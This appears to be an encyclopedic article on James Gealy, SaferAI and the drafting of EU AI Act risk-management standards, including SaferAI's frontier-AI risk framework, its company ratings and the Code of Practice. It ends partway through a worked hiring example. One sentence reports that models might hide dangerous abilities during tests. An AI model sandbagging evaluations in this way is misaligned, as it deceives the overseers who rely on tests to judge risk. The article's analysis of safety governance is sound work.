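# James Gealy and AI risk management standards for the EU AI Act

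## Gealy's route into AI standards and what the AI Act required of them, to 2024

James Gealy is an electrical engineer who used to work on spacecraft and now leads standards work at SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He co-leads the drafting of a European standard on AI risk management. If the European Commission approves the standard, companies will be able to follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Apart from its outright bans, the Act's strictest duties fall on providers of high-risk AI systems, which are systems for uses the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring or medical devices. Legislators wrote those duties in general terms and left the engineering detail to standards committees, so Gealy's work will help determine what the law means in practice.

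### From spacecraft to SaferAI

Gealy spent fifteen years in the American and European space industries. According to the web page for a podcast interview, Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), he worked in spacecraft testing and operations at Northrop Grumman and Airbus, with experience of quality and risk management, technical procedures and information security. The OECD's short biography, *James Gealy*, adds that he interned at NASA, trained people to operate satellites, and worked on testing and launching spacecraft that supply the International Space Station. More recently, he helped defence contractors improve the cybersecurity of the infrastructure they use to test spacecraft.

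The podcast's hosts, Michael Mainelli and Adam Leon Smith, say the Challenger disaster inspired the lessons about risk and quality management that Gealy brings to AI, but they don't list the lessons. The space shuttle broke apart after launch in 1986, and its crew of seven died. The connection is easy to see, because engineers had known before the launch that the seals in the shuttle's boosters were a problem, and quality management is largely about making sure that people record known faults and report them to someone with the authority to stop the work.

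Siméon Campos founded SaferAI and sits on its board. According to the OECD's *Siméon Campos*, the organisation works on standardisation, governance and risk management research, and has rated how well the leading AI companies manage risk. Campos is also a technical expert in the European and international standards bodies, so Gealy is not SaferAI's only link to the committees. The AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy* lists his two main committee posts as co-project leader of the European risk management standard, now numbered prEN 18228, and editor of ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, an international specification on benchmarking language models and red-teaming them (attacking them on purpose to find their faults). Committee members settle the text by consensus, so neither post makes him an author in the ordinary sense, and a clause in a draft is weak evidence of what any one member wanted.

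### How a harmonised standard comes about

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023) divide the standard-setting process under the AI Act into six steps in a guide hosted by the Future of Life Institute.

The process starts with a request from the Commission. It adopted the one for the AI Act on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act's final text appeared, and asked for delivery by 30 April 2025. The request covered ten areas: risk management, data governance and quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Because the request predated the Act, the Commission adopted an amended version in June 2025, which StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of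 the EU AI Act* identifies as C(2025) 3871.

AI standards are next drafted in CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the joint committee of two European standards bodies, which first met in June 2021 in anticipation of a request. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts in its working groups. Confidentiality rules forbid those experts to disclose discussions or working drafts, which is one reason the public record holds so little of what Gealy or anyone else argued for in the working groups. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that "shall" marks a requirement in a draft, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. A table at the back, Annex Z, maps the standard's clauses to the articles of the law that they support.

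A complete draft then goes to public enquiry. National standards bodies collect comments from their countries, and the comments often conflict. The working group must compromise or reject some of them, and a country whose comments it rejects may vote against the standard later. If the comments are very hostile, the draft may have to be rewritten and go through a second enquiry. Pouget and colleagues point out that the group can also avoid conflict by dropping whatever proved controversial, but the standard may then no longer cover everything the Commission asked for.

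The national bodies then hold a formal vote to accept or reject the revised text, and those voting yes may attach only minor edits. CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard. Publication alone has no legal effect under the Act. The Commission still has to assess whether the text satisfies the request and matches the law. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

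Once a standard is cited, anyone who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission's amended request bases this presumption of conformity on Article 40 of the Act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the burden of proof then shifts to public authorities, who must disprove conformity. Providers may ignore the standard, but they must then defend their own reading of the law and their own methods. The presumption doesn't release anyone from the underlying duty.

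Accounts differ on who checks the drafts. Bisconti and Galisai describe the usual arrangement, in which independent consultants appointed by the Commission scrutinise Annex Z. Pouget and colleagues report that the Commission chose to do the assessment itself for the AI Act. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) supports their account. It reports that Commission officials confirmed at JTC 21's plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025 that they would assess every requested standard before it went to enquiry. ETUC provides the secretariat, and a JTC 21 task group reviews the newsletter.

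That meeting also gives a fair picture of who sits in JTC 21. About 200 people registered, from 22 European countries, with observers from Japan and Canada. Consumers, trade unions and small businesses were each represented by a European organisation (ANEC, ETUC and SBS), and several non-profits came in their own right, including Equinet and the 5Rights Foundation. SaferAI's representatives attended as members of their national delegations. They can draft and persuade, but their countries hold the vote. The committee's chair, Hallensleben (2025), wrote in slides for an event at that plenary that the power to decide lies with the national standards bodies of roughly 25 countries. Commission officials also sit in as counsellors, who comment on drafts but don't write them.

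Critics of the system say large technology companies dominate it because they can afford to send people to unpaid meetings for years. A small non-profit has an expert in a leading drafting role, which is a partial counterexample, but one case is weak evidence about the balance of the whole committee.

### What Article 9 demands

The risk management standard is meant to support Article 9 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk management system throughout the product's life. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. In EU product law, a hazard is a potential source of harm.

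The text, which the European Commission's *Article 9* reproduces in full, sets out a cycle. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the system can pose to health, safety or fundamental rights when used as intended. It estimates and evaluates the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and later evaluates any others that monitoring after the sale reveals. It then adopts measures against the risks it has identified. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design or development, or by giving users adequate technical information.

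The measures follow a fixed order of preference. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. It must then use controls to address risks that design cannot eliminate, and finally provide information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that deploy the system. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes the same three steps for machinery and medical devices, such as rounding a surgical instrument's edges before considering a warning label.

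Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. One hazard is that the model has learned from past hiring to score women lower. The company would estimate how often this happens and how badly it harms the people affected, then change the training data or the model. It would then perhaps add human review of rejections, and finally tell employers about any remaining weakness. It would also have to test the software before sale, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance, and consider whether the system is likely to harm minors or other vulnerable groups.

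Some risk will remain, and Article 9 requires that this residual risk, both for each hazard and for the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable". Most of the difficulty in the standard comes from this requirement. The Act doesn't specify who makes the judgement or how to measure acceptability, although Article 8 requires compliance to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. Pouget and colleagues ask "acceptable to whom?" and suggest that a standard could describe who should make the judgement, when to consult the people affected, and how to estimate the remaining risk. They contrast AI with food safety, where experts can set a permitted level of lead in parts per million and a laboratory can check it. They think such numerical limits are unlikely for high-risk AI, because the field is too varied and lacks decades of experience with settled product types.

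Before the clause became law, *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, an article on the negotiating texts, called the Commission's original approach unworkable. That version required "any" residual risk to be judged acceptable, and the article supported amendments that would bring in reasonableness and a weighing of costs and benefits. The final text refers more narrowly to the "relevant" residual risk of each hazard, but it still doesn't set a threshold for acceptable risk.

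### Why the international standards did not fit

When the Act passed, ISO/IEC SC 42, the international committee for AI standards, had already published two standards relevant to AI risk, both in 2023. ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management, extends ISO 31000, the general standard on risk. The OECD (2026) notes that any organisation can adapt its guidance to its own situation. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out a management system for AI, and organisations can seek certification against it.

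The problem is that these documents address risks to the organisation. *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* quotes ISO 31000, which defines risk management as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organisation with regard to risk". For the company that sells the hiring software, biased rankings are a risk because they might bring lawsuits, lost customers or bad press, and it could reasonably respond by buying insurance. The Act is concerned with the applicant who didn't get an interview, and insurance doesn't help them.

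Gealy is a named author of few texts, and the fullest public accounts of the gap between international standards and the AI Act come from Commission staff. In the European Commission's webinar *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* on 30 May 2024, Tatjana Evas compared the Act's definition of risk with the other common one, the effect of uncertainty on an expected result, which includes positive effects as well as negative ones. Josep Soler Garrido of the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's research service, then listed how ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 differ from the Act. The two standards have different aims and terms, focus more on organisations than on products, contain much guidance but few requirements, and do not cover some of the Act's technical requirements.

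Later in 2024 Soler Garrido, Evas and five colleagues turned this into a brief for the people writing the new standards. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own, but several of them worked on the Act at the Commission, so drafters had good reason to read it closely. The authors asked for standards that put risks to individuals first and cover the product from conception to use on the market. The requirements should be clear enough to verify, applicable across sectors, consistent with one another and up to date with current techniques, including high-risk systems built on general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The authors also warned that too many abstract requirements would burden providers without making anything safer.

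They were more specific about risk management. The standard should give strong assurance, with documented evidence, that the provider has found and dealt with all relevant foreseeable risks, and testing should show that the chosen measures work. It should specify the process, outcomes, criteria and priorities that providers must observe, but need not prescribe particular measures for every system. They pointed drafters to existing product safety standards as a model, but cautioned that those standards gave little guidance on software that keeps changing or on fundamental rights.

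The request is hardest to satisfy for fundamental rights. A product safety engineer can plot a hazard's severity against its likelihood to see whether it needs more work, but there is no settled scale for the severity of discrimination or a loss of privacy, and the EU's Charter contains fifty rights. Pouget and Zuhdi found that ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 contain instructions to set criteria for acceptable risk but no meaningful guidance on how. They also found that European standard setters were reluctant to set thresholds themselves because they felt they lacked the expertise and authority, and that consumer and digital rights groups agreed such decisions belong to democratic bodies. A new standard could therefore correct whose risks count and still leave the level of acceptable risk to the provider. prEN 18228 follows this approach. Its scope, published on *AI Risk Management*, a project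 page of the German standards body DIN, excludes risks faced by organisations and requires providers to set objective acceptability criteria, but specifies no acceptable level.

### The case for reusing them anyway

Writing a separate European standard has drawbacks. Bisconti, who was listed in 2024 as editor of JTC 21's trustworthiness standard, and Galisai argue that European standards should import or reference global clauses wherever possible, because this spares companies that operate worldwide from conflicting demands and brings supporting tools to market sooner. A firm that has already built its processes around ISO/IEC 42001 may otherwise have to maintain two sets of them. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers also favours international standards, to stop countries from using their own to keep out imports. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work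 plan*, an earlier JRC study by Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023), found that the international standards then under consideration already covered part of what the Act would require.

JTC 21 accepted much of this argument. According to the status table attached to the September 2024 issue of ETUC's newsletter, the committee's general policy was to build on international work to limit divergence and save time. It was developing its logging standard jointly with ISO/IEC and had adopted ISO/IEC 23894 as a European standard. But adoption alone confers no presumption of conformity, and the JRC authors noted that a document containing only guidance cannot confer it at all. The Commission would not harmonise ISO/IEC 42001, according to the table. For risk management and trustworthiness, the committee declined to develop standards jointly with ISO/IEC, citing the specific European context.

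That decision looks right on content. Bisconti and Galisai accept that European text must be precise where the law has no global counterpart, and a duty to judge the risk that remains for other people is a strong candidate. The drafters also didn't have to abandon international practice. The Act's definition of risk matches ISO Guide 51, the international guide on safety, so the choice was partly between two international traditions, one built around organisations and the other around products. Cost is an argument for precision as well as against it, since vague standards leave each provider to pay for its own interpretation of the law, which is hardest on small companies.

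Work on the European risk management standard formally began on 9 April 2024, barely a year before the Commission's deadline for all the requested standards. By September, three groups were working on terminology, risk acceptability and how to fit the standard to existing risk management frameworks. The committee's chair was by then telling journalists to expect the requested standards at the end of 2025, about eight months late. Renaud di Francesco, who chaired the task group writing the risk management standard, died suddenly at the very end of 2024, ETUC's February 2025 newsletter reported.

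## SaferAI's risk management framework, company ratings and input to the Code of Practice, 2024 to 2025

While JTC 21 drafted requirements for high-risk AI systems, Gealy's colleagues at SaferAI worked on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. People can use general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, for many tasks, and the AI Act regulates these models separately. Article 9 does not specify how much risk is acceptable for high-risk systems, and the same question arises for general-purpose models. SaferAI argued that companies should state acceptable risk as a number, published a method for doing so, and scored the leading companies on how close they came.

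Gealy is credited on little of this work. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) described the method in full in February 2025. The paper has six authors, who thank Gealy and nine other people for their input. The OECD's profile *Henry Papadatos* credits Papadatos, SaferAI's managing director, with leading the company ratings, while its profile of Gealy mentions only his standards work and earlier career. Gealy co-wrote a later paper on the same subject, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), with 28 others, including Papadatos and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI.

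### How the framework works

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published policies for managing catastrophic risks, and thirteen more developers promised to do so at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Campos and colleagues thought these policies largely ignored what other industries know about risk management. Companies did not say how much risk they would tolerate, rarely estimated risk in numbers and did not search for risks systematically. SaferAI's framework has four components: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

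To identify risks, a developer starts with those that researchers have already described. It may leave one out only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and it must record the reason. Testers inside and outside the company then attack the model to find new risks, without a fixed list of dangers to look for. Campos and colleagues give the example of a model that can read very long documents. Such a model can use knowledge that the user supplies to help make a biological weapon, whereas a developer might assume that it can use only knowledge from its training. For each serious risk, the developer writes out the steps that lead from the model's abilities to real harm, so that experts can estimate how likely each step is.

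Analysis begins with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the company commits not to exceed. Ideally the company states it as a probability and a severity over a period of time, such as a given chance per year of a given amount of economic damage. Where severity is hard to measure, the company can describe a scenario in words and put a number only on its probability. One of the paper's examples is a 10% limit on the yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

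Nobody can measure a probability of that kind directly, so the company turns it into two quantities it can measure. A key risk indicator, usually a score on a capability test, is a proxy for the danger, and a key control indicator is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards. The company sets their thresholds in pairs, so that if the model reaches a certain score, the safeguards must reach a certain strength. If they can't, the company must stop development until they do.

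The paper works through one fictional example, in which the risk tolerance is a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage. The risk indicator is a score of 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks for language models. The control indicator is security level 3 on a scale of how well a company protects a model from theft. A company whose model scores 60% must reach that security level, but it chooses how, for example by restricting which programs may run on its servers or watching for insider threats.

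The paper doesn't give the estimates that connect these three figures, but invented ones can illustrate the connection. Suppose experts judge that criminals who stole the model would have a 10% chance of causing that much damage within a year. The company must then keep the chance of theft below 10% a year, because 10% of 10% is 1%. If a better model raised the criminals' chances to 50%, the limit on theft would fall to 2%, and the company would need stronger security. Any two of the quantities determine the third. The case covers only theft, but criminals can also pay for access. The company would need another pair of thresholds for that route, perhaps with the rate at which users get past the model's safeguards as the control indicator.

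Risk treatment means putting safeguards in place and checking that they keep working. Containment measures limit who can get hold of the model, and deployment measures, such as filters on inputs and outputs, limit what users can do with it. Campos and colleagues think that neither will be enough beyond some level of capability, and that developers will then need "assurance processes" to show that a dangerous model won't cause harm. They acknowledge that no such process offered strong guarantees for language models in early 2025, and ask companies for credible plans to develop one. Read strictly, their rule on missing safeguards would halt work on any model dangerous enough to need an assurance process.

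The developer has to repeat its tests during training and after release, and its testers must try as hard as a real attacker would to bring out the model's dangerous abilities. Outside experts should check the test methods and run their own tests. Campos and colleagues want most of the preparation to happen before the final training run, partly because safeguards take time to build and a company with a release date is under pressure to cut corners.

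The governance part of SaferAI's framework sets out who is accountable for risk. A senior manager owns each risk and makes the decisions about it. A chief risk officer advises and challenges those managers but owns no risks, so that nobody reviews their own decisions. The board supervises management, and internal auditors report to a board committee rather than to the managers whose work they inspect. Staff need a way to raise problems without fear of retaliation.

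### Can methods from aviation and nuclear power transfer?

Much of this comes from older industries. Nuclear and aviation engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines event trees (what could follow from an initial fault) with fault trees (what could have caused a given failure). Protecting staff who report problems is an aviation practice known as "just culture". Board risk committees and internal audit are standard in banks and listed companies. Numerical risk tolerances also have a precedent in aviation, where the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

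AI developers do not have the kind of evidence on which the aviation figure rests. An aircraft type flies for decades with few changes, so its fleet builds up a long record, and engineers can test a part until it breaks. AI companies replace their models within months, and there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Many of the feared harms also depend on a person who, unlike a mechanical fault, adapts when a safeguard blocks the way.

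SaferAI staff replied in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Towards quantitative AI risk management*, that companies already choose a level of risk, whether or not they write it down. They illustrate this with a conversation about Anthropic's safeguards for one class of model. One person says a certain scenario could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance at about 5% and thinks that is acceptable, since it would be hard to get much lower. Testing the model can't settle their disagreement, which is about how much risk is acceptable. On the lack of data, SaferAI staff cite the history of nuclear power. Early estimates of reactor risk were poor, but making them forced experts to publish their methods and accept criticism, and both the estimates and the reactors improved.

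That is a good argument for making estimates, but a weaker one for using them to decide whether a model may go ahead, because nuclear analysts could at least collect failure rates for pumps and valves while they waited for better data on meltdowns. Campos and colleagues concede much of this. They write that current methods cannot rigorously show that a set of safeguards keeps risk below the tolerance, and that how harm would come about is still poorly understood in the field. Nobody could yet check whether a company had kept even a clear promise to stay below 1% a year.

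A company can adopt the borrowed governance practices, such as appointing a chief risk officer, without any failure statistics. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), an Oxford memo, compared companies' policies with established risk standards and found that the policies often left basic matters implicit, including how they defined risk, why the companies had chosen their thresholds and what a test result implied about likelihood and severity. Companies could explain these matters in words before anyone has reliable numbers.

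SaferAI's later work also compares AI with older industries. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that aviation and similar industries learned from their accidents, whereas some AI harms could be irreversible or global. Models might also hide dangerous abilities during tests. They conclude that AI developers need to act earlier than other industries did. These differences strengthen the case for precaution but also make the risks harder to quantify.

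### The company ratings

SaferAI published its first ratings on 2 October 2024, using an early version of the framework it published in full four months later. That version scored risk identification, risk tolerance and analysis, and mitigation from 0 (no risk management) to 5 (strong). It left out internal governance because SaferAI was concerned that governance affected all the other categories and would be counted twice. SaferAI rated six companies, none of which had volunteered. Chow (2024) reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that Anthropic came first with 2.2, which SaferAI labelled "moderate", and xAI last with 0. Campos explained that xAI had published almost nothing about risk management, so its score reflected a lack of documents as much as any known practice. SaferAI's main funders were Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn, and the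 computer scientist Yoshua Bengio endorsed the ratings.

The second edition, in July 2025, scored companies in percentages on 65 criteria. A company scored 0% on a criterion if its policy did not mention the practice, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The criteria included whether companies let third parties test their models and whether they disclosed how often they ran evaluations. The table compares the scores TIME reported that month with the results of the first edition.

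| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2 out of 5 (44%), "moderate" | 35% |
| OpenAI | "weak" | 33% |
| Meta | 14%, "very weak" | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | "weak" | 20% |
| xAI | 0% | 18% |

Mistral, the sixth company in the first edition, had also received a "very weak" rating. The changes between editions are hard to interpret because SaferAI had made its method more detailed, which its researchers said accounted for some of them. Anthropic's rating fell partly because, days before releasing its Claude 4 models, the company removed a commitment to have defences against insider threats in place by the time it released models of that calibre. Campos called this "very bad process" and also criticised Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 without safety information.

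Google DeepMind answered that the ratings did not take account of all its safety work. The objection is partly fair. Campos himself said that Google did some good safety research, but he marked the company down because its policies contained few firm commitments. SaferAI rates what companies promise in writing, so a careful company that promises little will do badly. A reader of the LessWrong post objected instead to the choice of companies, arguing that openly available models could cause the same harms a few years later, however responsibly the leading companies behave.

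### Twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria

In December 2025 Stelling and five colleagues, including Campos and Papadatos but not Gealy, published the most thorough of these assessments. They scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria derived from the February 2025 paper. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they gave a score, the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can identify the exact judgement it disputes.

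Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and most scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, which makes it almost impossible to tell later whether they kept their commitments.

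The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion. They took this as evidence that companies could do much better immediately, but it also means that nearly half of what SaferAI asks for appears in no company's framework. Such a company would score highest on governance, at 75%, and lowest on risk analysis and evaluation, at 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can follow precedents from other industries, while analysis needs methods that are still in development. If so, the low overall score is partly due to the immaturity of the field rather than companies' negligence, and the researchers say that low scores may be natural at this stage.

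They also say that written commitments may differ from practice, that scoring involves judgement, and that the criteria record whether a commitment exists more than how good it is. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk that August, Campos (2025) said that SaferAI had co-written the framework of G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi and one of the twelve. Readers can use the published quotations and reasoning to check whether G42 was treated more leniently.

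The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic has since revised its policy, in what Williams and Freund call its most significant update yet (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Stelling and colleagues had found that some companies weakened their commitments between versions without clear justification. The Future of Life Institute, which uses a broader method to grade companies, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

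### What the Code of Practice took up

These policies were voluntary until 2025, when the AI Act changed that for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Providers of these models can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in several rounds with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) appeared in March, with a participant survey that closed on 30 March. SaferAI had published its framework in February and probably wanted the Code to include the same elements: a stated risk tolerance, thresholds with matching safeguards, independent testing, and a separation between people who take risks and people who check them.

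The safety and security chapter of the final text, from July 2025, contains much of this. Companies that sign must write a safety and security framework and give it to the Commission's AI Office. They must identify systemic risks, model how harm could occur, and estimate its probability and severity. For each risk, they must define measurable tiers, normally based on what the model can do, and explain which safeguards each tier requires. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.

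The Code resembles SaferAI's framework most closely on governance. Commitment 8 requires companies to allocate four responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. These correspond to the board, the risk owner, the chief risk officer and the auditors in SaferAI's framework. The Code also requires companies to give those responsible enough resources and to promote a healthy risk culture.

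The resemblance between Commitment 8 and SaferAI's framework doesn't by itself establish that SaferAI influenced the Code. In its report, the Commission traces Commitment 8 to best practice in other safety-critical industries, where SaferAI also found its model. In his talk, Campos said that the Code had "largely improved upon" SaferAI's framework, and he claimed no credit for particular clauses.

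The Code does not require a numerical risk tolerance. A company may express its estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", and it decides for itself which risks are acceptable, subject to the AI Office's supervision. Campos and colleagues had argued that regulators should in principle set the tolerance through a democratic process, as they do in aviation, and that companies should set it only until then. Methods for estimating risk were poor, so the drafters had good reason not to require a number. But without one, outsiders cannot easily tell whether two companies that both call their risks acceptable mean the same thing. A company could probably comply with the Code and still score badly on risk tolerance in SaferAI's ratings.

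Independent testing was more contentious. In March 2025, civil society groups protested that the third draft no longer made third-party evaluation the default, according to WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The final Code requires outside evaluators for some models, which Partnership on AI welcomed in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. It exempts models similar to ones already shown to be safe, and companies that search for a qualified evaluator without finding one. SaferAI's framework has no such exemptions. The Code also requires less public disclosure than SaferAI would like. Companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

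### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Gealy's own contribution is easier to find in a voluntary scheme. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on an eleven-action code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. They then asked the OECD for a way to monitor who was following it. The OECD produced a questionnaire on matters such as risk assessment and incident reporting, piloted it in mid-2024 and launched it in February 2025. Participating companies publish their answers. The first round brought in 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

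Z/Yen says that Gealy has been contributing to this framework, but not which parts. OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists SaferAI among the 17 organisations in the task force that informed it, but names no individuals. Papadatos's profile also mentions work on the Hiroshima process. Most of the other members were companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. SaferAI was rating these five at about the same time. The questionnaire sets no level of acceptable risk, but it makes companies' practices easier to compare, at least among those that choose to answer. In May 2026 the OECD released a shorter version to encourage smaller companies to join (OECD, 2026).

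## The draft European standard on AI risk management, 2024 to December 2026

Working Group 2 of JTC 21 began work in April 2024 on prEN 18228, the standard that Gealy co-leads. The schedule called for a public enquiry by 12 February 2025, but according to the standard's catalogue entry, it opened on 7 May 2026, nearly fifteen months late.

### Delays and the shortcuts of October 2025

The other requested standards were late too. The European Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that about a dozen of its officials had reviewed every draft in February 2025. In April, ETUC warned of delays in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025), but still expected drafts to go out for comment over the summer. The Commission moved its deadline from April to August 2025, and JTC 21 missed both dates. ETUC reported that Commission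 officials mostly blamed a shortage of technical expertise.

In mid-October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two shortcuts, which it calls exceptional and temporary. First, a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. Second, if a draft did well at public enquiry, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with their comments in the next version of the standard.

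Several committee members objected. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary of the dispute by the law firm CMS, reports that they warned the measures could undermine consensus, have serious unintended consequences and seriously harm standardisation. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith, a co-host of Gealy's podcast interview, describes heated arguments among hundreds of experts over working methods, participation and governance. Supporters replied that the public enquiry would remain open to everyone, and that companies needed the standards before the law applied to them.

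Skipping the vote seems to me a more serious problem than the small drafting group, because the group's drafts still had to go back to the working groups. Without the vote, if a national body found a real fault during the enquiry, the standard would still be published with that fault, and companies could gain a presumption of conformity from that text until the next version arrived.

prEN 18228 was probably not one of the six drafts. CMS describes those as covering trustworthiness, datasets and bias, and the risk management group was still working in the ordinary way that autumn. ETUC reported in December that the group was finishing a review of more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the text. To save time, it had set aside contributions for a catalogue of AI risks, which Working Group 2 planned to take up again in 2026. Whether the shortcut on voting will apply to prEN 18228 is unclear.

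The group was also rewriting the scope to clarify who has to follow the standard. The Slovenian catalogue still has what appears to be the older version. That version covered people and organisations that provide, use or are affected by AI products, as well as effects on markets and society. The new scope addresses only providers, and only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reported that the group finished the draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission with the revised scope. The enquiry began at least four months later.

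The foreword names only JTC 21 as the draft's author, so it gives no clue to which clauses Gealy wrote.

### What the draft takes from product safety and medicine

The draft is 71 pages long. Standards bodies sell the full text, but anyone can preview the contents list, introduction, scope and many of the definitions. These parts are enough to show what the drafters modelled it on.

The drafters took the definitions of hazard, hazardous situation, risk and residual risk from the safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51, adding only a few notes. The definitions of severity and risk management come from ISO/IEC Guide 63, a guide for writers of medical device standards. The "risk management file" comes from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. The definition of informed consent comes from a standard on clinical investigations, but the drafters replaced "clinical investigation" with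 testing in real-world conditions.

ISO 14971 also supplied most of the draft's structure. The headings in both documents run from management responsibilities through risk analysis, evaluation and control to overall residual risk and monitoring after sale. JTC 21 added a clause on testing, a longer treatment of risk acceptability criteria, and the term "risk scenario". The draft has no heading for benefit-risk analysis, which has its own section in ISO 14971. Under that section, a manufacturer may accept a residual risk that fails its criteria if the medical benefits outweigh it.

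The largest change is to the definition of harm. In Guide 51, harm covers injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. JTC 21 removed damage to property and the environment as harms in their own right and added "interference with fundamental rights". Damage to a power station still counts if it can injure people or interfere with their rights, but the owner's financial loss does not.

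prEN 18228 defines interference broadly, as "impairment of the protection provided", and notes that it can occur without anyone suffering detriment. If someone reads your personal information without your consent, that interferes with your right to privacy even if nothing else happens and you never find out. The draft also separates absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to interfere with under certain conditions. A further category covers rights that private companies, as well as states, have a legal duty to protect.

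### The process in order, with an invented example

Suppose a company sells a CV screener that handles 1,000 applicants with career gaps each year. It wrongly rejects 120 of them (12%), compared with 4% of other applicants. The figures are invented, and the steps in this example follow the draft's headings and definitions.

The first task is to set the **risk acceptability criteria**. Management needs a policy for setting them, and the draft has separate procedures for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk. The company decides that the rate of wrongful rejection for applicants with career gaps may exceed the rate for others by at most 2 percentage points. It writes this into its risk management plan before it tests anything, so that it can't choose a limit to fit the results. The risk management file holds the records that the process produces.

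Risk analysis starts with the intended purpose, which here is to rank applicants for a recruiter to review. The company must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under the draft, misuse can be intentional or unintentional, and the definition includes misuse resulting from interaction with other AI systems. For example, an employer might reject everyone below a certain score without reading their CVs, or applicants might use a chatbot to write CVs that trick the screener.

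The company then identifies hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations. The hazard is that the model has learned to treat a career gap as a sign of a poor worker. The hazardous situation arises when someone with a gap applies to an employer who uses the software. The risk scenario would be a chain of events in which the model gives a low score, the recruiter trusts it, and nobody reads the CV. Developers using SaferAI's framework also write out the steps that lead to harm, but safety engineers do this in many industries, so the similarity is weak evidence of Gealy's influence.

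To estimate the risk, the company considers how likely and how severe the harm is. Under the draft, probability includes exposure to the hazardous situation and any chance to avoid or limit the harm. An applicant who can easily ask for a review therefore faces a lower risk than one who is refused automatically. Severity doesn't have to be a number. To evaluate the risk, the company compares the estimate with the criterion. Here the difference is 8 points and the limit is 2, so the company has to act.

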